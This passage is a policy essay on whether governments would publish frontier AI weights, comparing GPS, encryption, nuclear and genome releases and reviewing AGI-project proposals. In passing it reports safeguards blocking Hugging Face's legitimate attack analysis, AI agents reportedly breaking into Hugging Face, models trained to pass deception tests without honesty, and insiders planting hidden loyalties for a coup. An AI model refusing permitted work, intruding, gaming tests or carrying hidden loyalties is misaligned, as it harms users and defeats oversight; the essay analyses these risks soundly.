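*The Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a RAND study for the White House, puts the cost of developing and deploying GPS at more than $10 billion over two decades. The satellites send a coarse signal that anyone can use and a precise one that the military encrypts. According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), the designers expected the coarse signal to be accurate to about 100 metres and the precise one to about 10, but tests showed a much smaller difference. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended limiting civilians to an accuracy of 300 to 500 metres.

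In September 1983, the White House (1983) offered civilian aircraft the use of GPS once the system was ready. Earlier that month, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. The Defense Department had already decided to limit civilian users to an accuracy of 100 metres. From March 1990 it enforced this limit with a feature called Selective Availability, which varied the satellites' clocks and could add errors to their orbit data. Military receivers had keys that let them remove the errors.

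The feature soon caused problems for the American military. The military switched the errors off during the 1991 Gulf War because it had too few military receivers and had hurriedly ordered more than 10,000 commercial ones.

Civilians had also found a way round the deliberate errors. A ground station at a precisely known position can calculate the error in the GPS signal and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. The National Research Council found that commercial and government services using this method, known as differential GPS, routinely came close to 1-metre accuracy in most populated parts of the world. The US Coast Guard and the Federal Aviation Administration were planning networks of their own, so parts of the government were paying to correct errors that the Defense Department had introduced. Russia's rival system, GLONASS, had no deliberate errors.

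The two 1995 studies made different recommendations. The National Research Council concluded that relying on degradation "will ultimately fail". It recommended that the government turn the errors off immediately and jam the civilian signal wherever an enemy might use it. It would have kept the encrypted military signal, which American forces could use while jamming the civilian one. Pace and colleagues found no compelling reason to keep or end the errors in peacetime, but advised keeping them as a military option until the armed forces had other ways to deny an enemy the signal.

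In its *Defense Authorization Conference Report*, Congress then required the Defense Department to stop degrading the GPS signal after 1 May 1996 unless it submitted a plan to develop other ways of denying GPS to hostile forces. The White House promised in its *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996) to end the degradation within a decade, giving the armed forces time to prepare.

The US government stopped deliberately degrading civilian GPS signals on 1 May 2000, four years after committing to do so. In his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000), Clinton said that the military had shown it could deny GPS in a single region and that threat assessments predicted minimal effect on national security. By then GPS had more than 4 million users and an $8 billion market, according to the White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning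 System (GPS)* (2000). In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of GPS satellites without the ability to degrade civilian signals, according to the official page *Selective Availability*.

### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project, which began in 1990, read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA for about $3 billion. Its main funders were the US government and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity. The energy department took part because it had long studied how radiation damages genes. But nobody treated the sequence as a military secret, so the project is useful mainly as a comparison with the other three.

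The main obstacle to releasing human genome data was scientific custom. David Haussler, who helped assemble the genome, says in the UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research* that successful biologists used to hold on to their data for as long as they could. The American genome institute, NHGRI, initially gave its researchers six months to release their data. In February 1996 the project's leaders met in Bermuda and agreed to release sequences within 24 hours. NHGRI made this a rule for its large sequencing grants in April 1997.

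Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018), in *The Bermuda Triangle*, trace the daily sharing of genome data to biologists studying a small worm, *C. elegans*. Their laboratories shared data because it helped them catch errors and avoid repeating one another's work. Early release also made it harder for companies to patent genes, a growing worry at the time.

The public project kept publishing its data even though competitors also benefited. Celera, founded in 1998 to sequence the genome faster, used the public data alongside its own, which it sold to subscribers.

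### What led governments to release them

A government might release a technology because secrecy has stopped working, because civilians want it badly enough, or because the state keeps something better for itself.

| Release | Had secrecy stopped working? | Was civilian demand large? | Did the state keep something better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth Report, 1945 | Partly; the bombings had shown that a bomb was possible | No commercial demand | Yes, bomb designs and production methods |
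| Reactor knowledge, 1954–55 | Partly; Britain and the Soviet Union had their own programmes | Yes, for electricity | Yes, weapon designs |
| Encryption, 2000 | Yes | Yes, for online trade | Only in part |
| Full civilian GPS accuracy, 2000 | Largely | Yes | Yes, the encrypted signal and regional jamming |
| Genome data, 1996 | There was no military secret | Yes, among researchers | No |

The failure of secrecy best explains the release of encryption software, since anyone abroad could get the software that the controls covered. But states don't always release a technology once secrecy has failed. GCHQ stayed silent about its discovery of public-key encryption for about twenty years after other researchers had published the idea. The Soviet Union had copied an American bomb design by 1949, yet the United States has never published that design, because smaller states and terrorists could still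 learn from it. A government would have the same reason to withhold the weights of a frontier model that a rival state had stolen.

Civilian demand contributed to the later releases but did not determine their timing. GPS had a large civilian market by 1995, yet the US government kept adding errors to the civilian signal for another five years. The Smyth Report came out when nobody outside the government had a commercial use for it.

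The advantages the state kept for itself better explain the timing of the GPS decision. By 1995 officials knew that users could correct the errors, but they waited until they could block the signal in a war zone. Encryption fits this explanation less well. In 2003 the US National Security Agency approved a public cipher, designed by two Belgians, for protecting top-secret information. The government kept its classified ciphers and its skill at breaking other people's, but civilians now had encryption that the government trusted with its own secrets.

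These cases cannot show how much each cause mattered, because all three applied to GPS. Three of the four cases are mainly American, and all four are well known partly because they ended in some kind of release. The list omits technologies that governments have kept entirely secret, so it probably makes governments look more open than they are.

The record suggests that a government's decision would depend on whether its model is at the frontier. Secrecy protects very little if a model is behind the frontier. A frontier model is more like the atomic bomb designs of 1945. If a government followed the same pattern, it would publish the weights only after others had caught up or once it had a better model to keep secret.

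Officials also took a long time to decide. Nine years passed between the 1946 Act and the Geneva conference, and more than twenty between the discovery of public-key encryption at American universities and the rules of January 2000. Open models have recently caught up with closed ones in three to seven months. If a government took even two years to approve a release, its model would probably be well behind the frontier by then, and the decision would matter much less.

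### Where the comparisons fail for model weights

**Nuclear research.** The Smyth Report explained the principle behind the atomic bomb, but a reader who wanted to build one still needed uranium or plutonium, and the factories to produce them had taken up most of the Manhattan Project's budget. Someone who downloads a model's weights has the finished product and needs only computers to run it. The closest AI equivalent of the Smyth Report would be a paper explaining how a state trained its model, published without the weights. Nuclear officials could also release reactor science while withholding bomb designs, but publishing a model's weights releases both its knowledge of medicine and its ability to attack computers.

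The comparison therefore makes publication look safer than it is. It can also exaggerate a model's danger, because nobody has shown that any existing model could do as much harm as a nuclear weapon.

**GPS.** When the US government stopped deliberately adding errors to the civilian GPS signal in 2000, it still owned the satellites. It could degrade the signal again, jam it or switch it off, and until 2007 it kept the option of restoring the errors on future satellites. Pace and colleagues warned that restoring them would be politically difficult once people depended on the better signal, but it remained technically possible. Because the government kept control of the system, ending the errors was closer to improving a free online model than to publishing its weights, which would let users run their own copies.

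Users can improve a weakened model, as they could a degraded GPS signal. Differential GPS receivers needed a constant stream of corrections, and an army could cut it off by jamming the broadcasts or destroying the ground stations. But a user who trains a weakened model to recover a missing ability can keep the improved copy indefinitely.

**Encryption.** Encryption software is the closest comparison because, like model weights, it is a file that anyone can copy. But a competent programmer could write a strong encryption program from published mathematics, and in 1995 MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book that people abroad could legally buy and scan. Secrecy therefore never had much chance of protecting encryption. Recreating a frontier model's weights from a description requires paying for the training, so secrecy can protect them until a competitor trains an equally good model or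 someone steals them.

Publishing an encryption method also makes it more trustworthy, because experts around the world can look for weaknesses and the designers can replace a method that fails. Outside inspection helps much less with model weights. Encryption mainly protects its users, although it can hide criminals from the police, whereas a frontier model could both carry out attacks and defend against them.

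Genome data is useful in pieces, so a laboratory studying one gene could use its sequence years before the genome project finished. The project's researchers also needed one another's results to do their own work. A model's weights are useful only as a complete set, and the team training them doesn't need outsiders to have a copy. The training data of a fully open model would be more comparable to the genome project's data than the weights are.

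The project's method of ensuring release applies more directly to models. Funders made publication a condition of funding before anyone had results to protect, as the European Commission has done with EUROPA. Their rule still needed revision because NHGRI had tied it to assembled sequences, and by the late 1990s some laboratories were using a method that assembled the pieces only late in a project. A funder of AI models could face the same problem if a developer kept calling its best model unfinished.

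Genetics has also become less open as the possible harm has grown. The Human Genome Project published a reference sequence pieced together from the DNA of several anonymous donors. Later studies collected DNA from large numbers of patients, who might be identifiable. Most of the data from those studies is now held in controlled databases, according to *Human Genome Project*, an article by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator.

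## Whether a single national AGI project would publish its weights

Some proposals would put the most capable AI under one government or a small group of allies. Such a project would aim to build the world's most capable model, so only the harder part of the release question applies to it. Its supporters' main reasons for centralising are also reasons to keep the weights secret. Critics' fear that a few officials would control everyone else is a better argument for sharing control than for letting anyone download the model.

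### What the proposals mean by AGI

The usual goal is *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which proposals define differently. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, defined it as systems that are at least as good as people in every kind of thinking and better than the sharpest human minds at every task, according to The Washington Times (2024). These two conditions differ, since a system that only equalled the best people would meet the first but not the second.

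*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, adds cost to the definition of AGI. To qualify, a system must do essentially every economically useful task that people do, more cheaply than human workers at any level of expertise. If necessary, a committee of experts would decide when a system met this definition.

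A model could be dangerously good at hacking long before it could do every job, so neither definition is a good guide to when a government should start withholding weights.

### An American project

The Commission's top recommendation in 2024 was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover". The recommendation does not mention publishing weights. The Commission called for multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so private firms would do much of the work and ownership of the model would depend on their contracts. But a government that funded the programme to reach AGI before its rivals would be unlikely to publish weights that those rivals could use.

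Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the final stage to take place in a SCIF, a secure room for classified work, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong essay *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*. *Situational Awareness* also urges laboratories to protect their weights and research secrets from Chinese spies, which is hard to combine with publishing a frontier model.

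In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) discusses how to make a centralised US project safer, but takes no position on whether the United States should centralise. She lists theft of the weights among the emergencies the project should prepare for, alongside threats of military action and power grabs by insiders. She also describes how the government might stop competitors using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The government could perhaps take so much of the available computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, though lawyers disagree about whether the Act allows this.

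### A project shared among allies

Forethought's 2026 proposal has a specific rule for releasing weights. It would create an intergovernmental organisation modelled on Intelsat, which built a satellite network and gave its members votes in proportion to their investment. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop the AI, and the organisation would own the resulting models.

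The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the rules, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Releasing a model's weights would count as a major decision, which would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders.

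If every share carried a vote, the United States would have 52%, which is 14.7 percentage points short of the two-thirds needed to publish. All nine founders together would have 67%, just enough to publish on their own. The rest of the world would have 48% and could not publish without the United States.

The calculation changes if companies buy shares, because the proposal gives them no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares were not counted, the United States would have 52/77, or 67.5%, of the votes, more than the two-thirds needed. It could then release a model alone, except that the proposal also requires five other founders to agree. The draft treaty at the end of the proposal omits that requirement and mentions only the two-thirds vote. Forethought warns that the details are almost certainly wrong, but this requirement would decide whether the allies had any real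 say.

The allies would also share physical control. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed. This is meant to stop the United States from seizing the model. It is fairly easy to protect a stored file this way. It is harder to protect the weights while the model is running, as the project would have to do, because the computers need them in usable form and half of those computers would be on American soil.

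The treaty's aims largely rule out publishing a dangerous model. It defines a "secure" model as one that even a state cannot steal and that nobody can realistically alter into an unsafe one. Published models currently fail the second test because people with the weights can cheaply remove safety training. The members could publish a model too weak to do much harm even if altered, but they could not publish AGI without a far better way to prevent tampering.

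Under Forethought's proposal, countries outside the project that stopped training frontier models would get cheap but restricted online access to the project's model, some of the equity, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that continued training would lose all AI-related trade. The proposal therefore offers other countries a share of the benefits instead of a copy of the model.

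### A "CERN for AI"

Other proposals are named after CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. A project that copied those terms would have a much stronger duty to publish than one modelled on Intelsat. But a "CERN for AI" could adopt CERN's international membership without its publication rule, and so might not publish its weights.

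In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) doubts that an international AGI project could keep secrets, because its staff would come from many countries and some might have diplomatic protection. He asks how it would prevent the theft of ideas, code or models before they were safe to use. Physicists at CERN don't have this problem, because nobody gains a weapon by copying their results. If Bostrom is right, an international project might fail to keep its weights secret even if every member government wanted it to.

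### A company open to investors

Bostrom prefers to leave AGI to one or more companies whose shares people and governments around the world could buy. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. He offers this partly as a fairer alternative to a national project, which would give most of the world no stake.

Bostrom supports the claim with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If they owned a national project equally and no one else owned any of it, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, which is slightly more equal. The gap is small and depends on his rough estimate for shares, though taxes on the company's profits would probably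 widen it.

Under Bostrom's plan, the company's shareholders would get profits and votes, but no copy of the model. The company would choose its own products, customers and terms, within the law. Bostrom's description of the plan does not discuss publishing the weights. He suggests storing some assets abroad, including the weights, to make them harder for the host government to seize, but the company would still control those copies.

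Wide ownership might even make publication less likely. If millions of people and several governments held shares in the company, they would all lose money if it gave away its main product. Bostrom does see one reason for the company to be generous, to avoid resentment from people who own no shares. It might offer some tools or models free or at cost, but these need not be its best.

### What governments have actually started

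The US government made its own comparison with the Manhattan Project in November 2025, when President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) directs the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories, and use them to train AI models for particular sciences. The order does not mention AGI or put private frontier laboratories under government control.

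The order neither requires nor forbids publishing weights. Under it, the department must write standard "model-sharing agreements" and set policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets. It must also vet people who want to use the mission's resources, and make outside partners follow the rules on classified information and exports. These requirements suit controlled sharing better than open release, since nobody can vet the users of a public file. But the department must also structure partnerships to "maximize public benefit", which an official could cite in favour of publishing a harmless model.

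By July 2026, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the mission, which covered 278 research projects (Stan, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, 2026). Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four (Huxiu, *美国启动创世纪计划*, 2026). Academics usually want to publish, so many of the university teams may release their models if their awards allow it.

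A specialised model can still be dangerous. Biotechnology is one of the mission's priority fields, and a model that could not hold a conversation might be the best in the world at designing proteins. Officials would need to compare it with other biology models before release, because a low score on a general capability index would be weak evidence that it was safe.

Trump's newer Super Intelligence Force makes policy and does not build models ("super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI). It has 120 days to report on matters such as cybersecurity, civil liberties and standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. In November 2026 Attorney General Todd Blanche said development would "continue to be powered by American innovators" (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026),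 which suggests the administration means to leave development to companies.

No government appears to have announced a centralised AGI project by December 2026. South Korea's planned frontier programme is less ambitious, since it would support a chosen developer and aim to come close to the best Chinese open models. A secret project could exist, and Aschenbrenner's forecast still has until the end of 2028 to come true.

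### Why a central project would keep its weights

Supporters of government control want fewer people to have AGI. The essay *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that each extra developer raises the risk of a reckless launch or a deliberate attack. It suggests that the United States and China might cooperate to limit the spread of AGI, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons, and persuade other countries to accept this by sharing the wealth AGI creates. Publishing the weights would defeat this purpose, because anyone with enough computers could then run the model.

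The essay reaches no firm conclusion on whether government control would be good overall. Such control could start a more hostile race between countries, and governments have a mixed record of stopping technology from spreading. According to the essay, they slowed the spread of nuclear weapons dramatically and missiles moderately, but failed with encryption.

Safety is another reason to keep a lead. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) explains that a developer far ahead of its rivals can stop and test its systems without being overtaken, while one that is barely ahead may feel it has to continue. A pause would be most valuable between human-level AI and systems far beyond it. If the project published its weights at that point, its rivals would catch up at once and it could no longer pause without falling behind. Even a government with no interest in military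 advantage might therefore refuse to publish.

The more completely a centralised project stopped its competitors, the longer its old models would remain too dangerous to publish. Today an open model usually matches a new frontier model within months, because many companies compete. Under Forethought's draft treaty, members could not train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's approval. That limit is about ten times the estimated training compute of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so companies could still publish models better than today's. But the project might train its own models with so much more compute that no open model matched them for many years.

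Even if a project didn't publish its weights, spies might steal them. Forethought expects a single project to have fewer systems to protect and more help from the government, but also to attract earlier and more serious attacks. It thinks centralisation would protect the weights better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill to steal them and would have an even stronger motive. A Chinese theft would defeat the argument about having time to pause, but the argument about proliferation would still hold if China kept the weights to itself.

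### Whether fear of concentrated power supports open weights

Forethought concluded in 2024, with great uncertainty, that centralising AGI development would probably do more harm than good, because it would give too much power to too few people. A single project would have no competitors with the knowledge and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best systems to the public. It would also work so closely with the president and his staff that neither could easily act as a check on the other.

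In the worst case, insiders could stage a coup by training the AI to secretly obey one person while it appeared loyal to the government, and few outsiders would have the expertise to notice. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* adds that past dictators needed workers, soldiers and informers, who could all refuse to cooperate. A government with capable enough AI might need far fewer of them. Secrecy would make abuse harder to stop. Bostrom points out that even Harry Truman, as vice president, was not told about the original Manhattan Project.

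Publishing the weights would be harder to undo than other safeguards. Forethought asks what would stop a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power. Leaders who wanted to keep power could dismiss an oversight board or shut down a public service, but they could not delete copies of the model that other people had already downloaded.

However, a copy of the weights would do little to balance the government's power. If the project could run ten million copies of its model at once and a university could run a thousand, publishing the weights would give both the same model, but the government would still have 10,000 times as many copies at work. The project could also keep its newest model secret, and its leaders would use that one in a coup. Publication would give the model to foreign dictators and criminals too. And the officials whose power publication was meant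 to balance would be the ones deciding whether to publish.

Other remedies would spread power without giving the model to everyone.

| Remedy | Who could use the model | Could the project's leaders undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the weights | Anyone with enough hardware | No, for models already published |
| An independent board and auditors | The project, under supervision | Yes, if they could ignore or change the law |
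| Several competing projects | Each project and its customers | Only by closing or taking over the others |
| Selling older weights to rival developers | Those developers and their customers | No, for copies already sold |
| Shared control among allies | The members, if enough of them agree | Not alone, if the technical locks hold |

Oversight is the weakest of these remedies against a determined leader, but it would catch problems that the others might miss. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create a board of technical experts that could block the project from training new models or expanding what existing ones may do. Staff would have a protected way to object, and a representative could speak for them to keep them anonymous. Staff would have to report test results regularly, and whenever training grew by a set amount or a model showed a listed ability. Auditors would need access to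 the weights to check for hidden loyalties, but they could examine the weights inside the project.

Several projects would be harder for one person to control, because each would have experts who could expose the others. But they might race one another and neglect safety. Forethought thinks regulation could feasibly limit this, though it admits that regulating such a new field well is hard.

Its proposal to sell weights would come closest to providing the benefits of publication. The leading project would have to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with at most a tenth of the *effective compute* used for its best one. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as well as the number of operations. If it grew tenfold each year, the weights on sale would be about a year behind the project's best model. Open models now trail closed ones by less than that, so the rule would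 add little today, but it could matter a lot if one project had pulled far ahead. Rivals would have copies that the leader could not withdraw. Unlike with published weights, criminals would have to steal them, but each sale would create another place to steal them from.

Shared control among allies protects governments from one another. It would protect citizens less if the member governments cooperated against them, and it would exclude most of the world. In its 2026 proposal, Forethought accepts that the list of founders is unjust to most people, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to stop one country from making every decision.

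Fear of concentrated power is therefore a good reason to give several strong institutions copies of the weights, or a veto over their use. It is also a reason to publish older models, so that the public doesn't fall too far behind. It supports publishing the best model only if a takeover by officials is a greater danger than misuse by everyone else, and if ordinary people would have enough computing power for their copies to make a difference. Nobody has good evidence for the first condition, and the second looks unlikely while a few governments and companies own most of the chips.

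### Publishing safety research alone

A project could keep its weights secret and still publish what it learned about safety. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes this for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Governments would publish their alignment training procedures, code and tests, along with the results of attempts to make their models misbehave. They would keep secret whatever made the models more capable.

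In the essay's example, the United States develops a method for detecting when an AI is being deceptive. If it kept the method secret, China would continue with a less safe system, and everyone would suffer if China lost control of that system. If it published the method, both countries would be safer and the United States would still have the more capable model. The essay concludes that publishing alignment research "costs nothing strategically".

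That is too strong, because some safety methods also make models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes models less likely to give harmful answers but also better at following instructions. The essay concedes this, and suggests removing the sensitive details where possible and otherwise accepting a small loss. The loss is probably smallest for tests and monitoring tools, but even those carry some risk. A developer that knows exactly how a test for deception works can train a model to pass it without making the model honest. A rival army might also deploy AI sooner if it could control the technology better.

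Outsiders would struggle to check the published research. The essay calls for independent teams to reproduce the results before the government uses a model. But a method that works on a weaker public model may fail on AGI, and nobody outside the project would have an AGI to test it on. Selected inspectors would therefore have to test the method on the project's own model and confirm that the project had used that method. The essay suggests international inspections like those for nuclear material, which would need far more cooperation than publishing a paper.

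A single project would also have less reason to publish such research than companies do today. Forethought notes that competing developers may share safety work to look more responsible than their rivals. A national project would have no domestic rivals, and its security staff might object to every paper. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* says agencies are unlikely to publish voluntarily, and recommends that legislatures require it before exceptions for national security become entrenched. Such a rule might help the project recruit, because many researchers would rather work where they can publish.

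Publishing safety research is easier to justify than publishing the weights, since most of it would help other countries avoid accidents without giving them the model. But publishing the research would do little about the concentration of power, because even if citizens could read how the government had trained its AI to behave, they would still need someone inside the project to tell them whom the AI obeyed.

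## Ways to share a state model without publishing its weights at once

A government that won't publish its best model's weights as soon as training ends can still share more than its safety research. It could publish the weights later, publish a weaker model now, give copies to people it trusts, run the model as a public service, or commit to publishing the weights if the model passes a risk evaluation. These arrangements matter mostly for a frontier model.

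### Delayed release

Moonshot chose a very short delay for Kimi K3, launching the model on 16 July 2026 and promising the weights later that month, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. A state that wanted to protect a lead could keep its weights secret for longer, until an open-weight rival matched its model on agreed tests. Officials would write the rule, but the release date would depend on the rival's progress.

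Suppose a state finished a model on 1 July 2026 that scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2, scored 51. Rogin and Frankel report that Kimi K3 scored 57, three points below the best closed American model. The state would have withheld its weights for up to four weeks, until K3's were published, so people could have downloaded its model only after a higher-scoring one was available.

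The result would be the same with other numbers. The state publishes its model only once an open-weight model scores at least as high, so the release never raises the best score among downloadable models. Publishing on 1 July would have raised that score by four points for a few weeks. That gain equals the state's lead over open models, so the rule protects the lead by denying the public the whole gain.

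The public would still benefit from advantages the tests don't measure. A Korean hospital might prefer a Korean model that scored 55 to a Chinese one that scored 57, because it handled Korean medical notes better or came from a developer the hospital trusted. A model like Apertus would meet the condition on its first day, so the rule would not delay the release of an ordinary national model.

A state willing to lose a few points of its lead could offer the public more by publishing its model's weights once a downloadable rival scored within that margin. With a margin of three points, a state model that scored 60 would have come out alongside Kimi K3 and raised the best downloadable score from 57 to 60.

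The choice of tests matters more than the margin. Kimi K3 came within three points of the best closed model on the general index but was far behind the leading closed models on ExploitBench's browser attacks. A state that checked only the general index could have released hacking abilities that no open model had. It should wait until open models have matched its model on every dangerous ability, so if they caught up in three months generally but took seven in hacking, the state would wait seven months.

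The delay could also become permanent. China's draft export rule might stop its companies from publishing their best models, and then no rival would trigger the release. If every developer adopted the same release policy, each would wait for another to publish first. A deadline, perhaps two years after training, would prevent this, but it could force the state to publish while its model was still well ahead. Officials would probably want the power to extend the deadline, and they might use it repeatedly.

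### A smaller or less dangerous version

A state could instead keep its best model closed and publish a weaker one immediately. The programme's managers would decide what to leave out, and the public could run and alter the weaker model without permission. Meta did something similar in 2026 when it kept Muse Spark closed and published Muse Glimmer. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) gives Muse Glimmer as an example of a model small enough for a personal device.

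A small model isn't necessarily safe. NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, a chapter of its 2024 report, notes that people use open models with well under 10 billion parameters to make sexual abuse images of children. Officials would need to test the weaker model itself before releasing it.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may work better than shrinking the model. Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* points out that the specialised data needed to adapt a model for dangerous work in fields such as biosecurity is often harder to get than the model. Someone who wanted to restore a missing ability would have to find that data first. Leaving material out is much less promising as a safeguard against hacking, because a model learns to attack software partly from the same code and documentation that make it useful to programmers.

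A 2025 position paper, *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*, proposes making laboratories publish small counterparts of their largest models, so that outsiders could study how they work and develop safety methods. According to the paper, methods developed on small models have worked on frontier ones. But outsiders can't use a small model to study how a large one uses abilities that only the large one has. The state would also choose the counterpart, and outsiders couldn't confirm that it closely resembled the secret model.

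### Copies for researchers and allies

Officials, or a committee they appointed, could give the full weights to selected researchers or friendly governments. Researchers with the weights could look for backdoors and study the model's internal calculations, which they usually can't do through an online service. Ordinary citizens would get the researchers' findings but not the model.

The main danger is a leak. Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about two weeks someone had posted them online. The danger grows with every copy. If each holder independently had a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 4.9% with five holders (1 − 0.99⁵) and about 39% with fifty. The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows why a state might share the weights with five laboratories but not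 with fifty.

Vetting users is safer when they get the model only as a service, without its weights. In June 2026, under pressure from the Trump administration, OpenAI said it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations that the federal government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI kept the weights, so it could still monitor how those organisations used the model and end their access.

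An ally may want a copy for that reason. The American order against Anthropic the same month showed how quickly foreigners can lose access to a service. A government with its own copy could keep using the model after a quarrel and run it on secret networks. But the ally could also pass the weights to someone else, so the state that shared them would be relying on its ally's security and good faith.

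### A service that anyone can use

A public body could run the model on its own computers and let everyone use it. It would keep the weights, set the rules and the price, and monitor use. Most people would gain more from this than from downloading the weights.

The cost of free public use depends heavily on how good the model is. Artificial Analysis found that its test tasks cost an average of $0.04 each with DeepSeek's most capable model and $2.75 with Anthropic's Fable, according to Hindustan Times. Suppose a state paid for 100 such tasks a year for each of its 10 million people. Those 1 billion tasks would cost $40 million at DeepSeek's price and $2.75 billion at Fable's. Everyday questions are easier than test tasks, and a state might pay less than the listed price, but free use of a frontier model would still be expensive, so officials would probably ration it.

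Safeguards can also block legitimate work. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the safeguards on frontier models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help analysing the attack. Its staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own servers, according to the Manhattan Institute. A public operator could loosen restrictions for security teams, but it would have to approve those teams before an emergency.

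If the state runs the service, the monitoring that prevents misuse would also let officials read what citizens ask. A journalist investigating the ministry in charge of the service would have good reason to avoid it. An independent operator with strict limits on keeping records would help, though the government could change those limits later. Rivals could also use the service's outputs to train their own models.

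### Release after a risk evaluation

A state could promise to publish a model in full if it passed a risk evaluation. If the model failed, the public would get nothing. During the evaluation, the state would keep the weights, and perhaps the most sensitive test results, secret. The evaluators might make the final decision or might only advise a minister.

The American testing scheme, by contrast, lets companies voluntarily give officials a model for up to 30 days before launch, according to Fortune (2026). It covers only closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national-security risks, though Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports no clear definition of "state-of-the-art". A frontier model whose developer planned to publish the weights would therefore fall outside the scheme, although its release would be the hardest to correct. Tech Policy Press argues that the reasons for official supervision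 of closed models also apply to open ones.

Evaluators could test what an open model can do without its safeguards, much as OpenAI did before it published gpt-oss. This would address the usual objection that testing the safeguards is pointless because people can sometimes remove them within minutes. Later improvements in technique could still make the published model more dangerous than it was when tested.

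The evaluators also need time and authority. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that a proposed framework for mandatory testing by CAISI, the American testing centre, provided too little of both. CAISI could not have blocked a release, and developers could have gone ahead if it missed the deadline. Releasing a model before testing is finished is far more serious for weights than for a service, because the operator can still switch a service off. But if weights stayed secret whenever the testers missed a deadline, a ministry could prevent publication by underfunding the testing.

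Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that released its first open-weight model in July 2026, wants to gather evidence in stages. According to SmarterX, *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes starting with a monitored service and widening access to a full release only if the evidence supports it. Early use would reveal much more about ordinary faults than about deliberate misuse, because criminals who know the operator is watching may wait until the weights are released.

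### The tiers in *Beyond the Binary*

*Beyond the Binary*, a paper from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, combines several of these arrangements. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a frontier model crossed a safety threshold but offered clear scientific benefits, only credentialed researchers could download it. They would have to meet security standards like those of UK Biobank, which lets approved researchers use its medical and genetic data. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without receiving the weights. A model too dangerous to release would stay unpublished.

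National AI safety institutes would set the thresholds and the tests. The paper recommends a *safety case*, in which a developer makes a precise claim about a model, presents evidence and explains why the evidence supports the claim. For example, a developer might claim that a novice could not use the model to break into an up-to-date browser. The evidence would include novices' attempts to do so with the model's safeguards removed, and the developer would have to explain why those attempts were a fair guide to what criminals would do. Specialists in fields such as chemical weapons would help design the tests, and security agencies could contribute classified information.

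The paper gives no numerical thresholds, so officials could put the same model in different tiers. It describes two reports from 2025 on biological risk, both of which found that current AI could not create a biological threat without expert help. The US National Academies studied specialised tools for tasks such as designing proteins and saw little immediate danger. RAND studied general language models and warned that they were approaching experts' performance. An evaluator who tested a state's model in only one of these ways could easily miss a risk that the other would find.

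A threshold can also be relative to existing open-weight models, or absolute. Suppose the best open-weight model could complete attacks on 5 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws and a new state model could do the same. The state model would pass a relative rule against exceeding the best open model, but fail an absolute rule against completing any attack. The relative rule measures the marginal risk of a release, while the absolute rule keeps the permitted level of capability from rising over successive releases.

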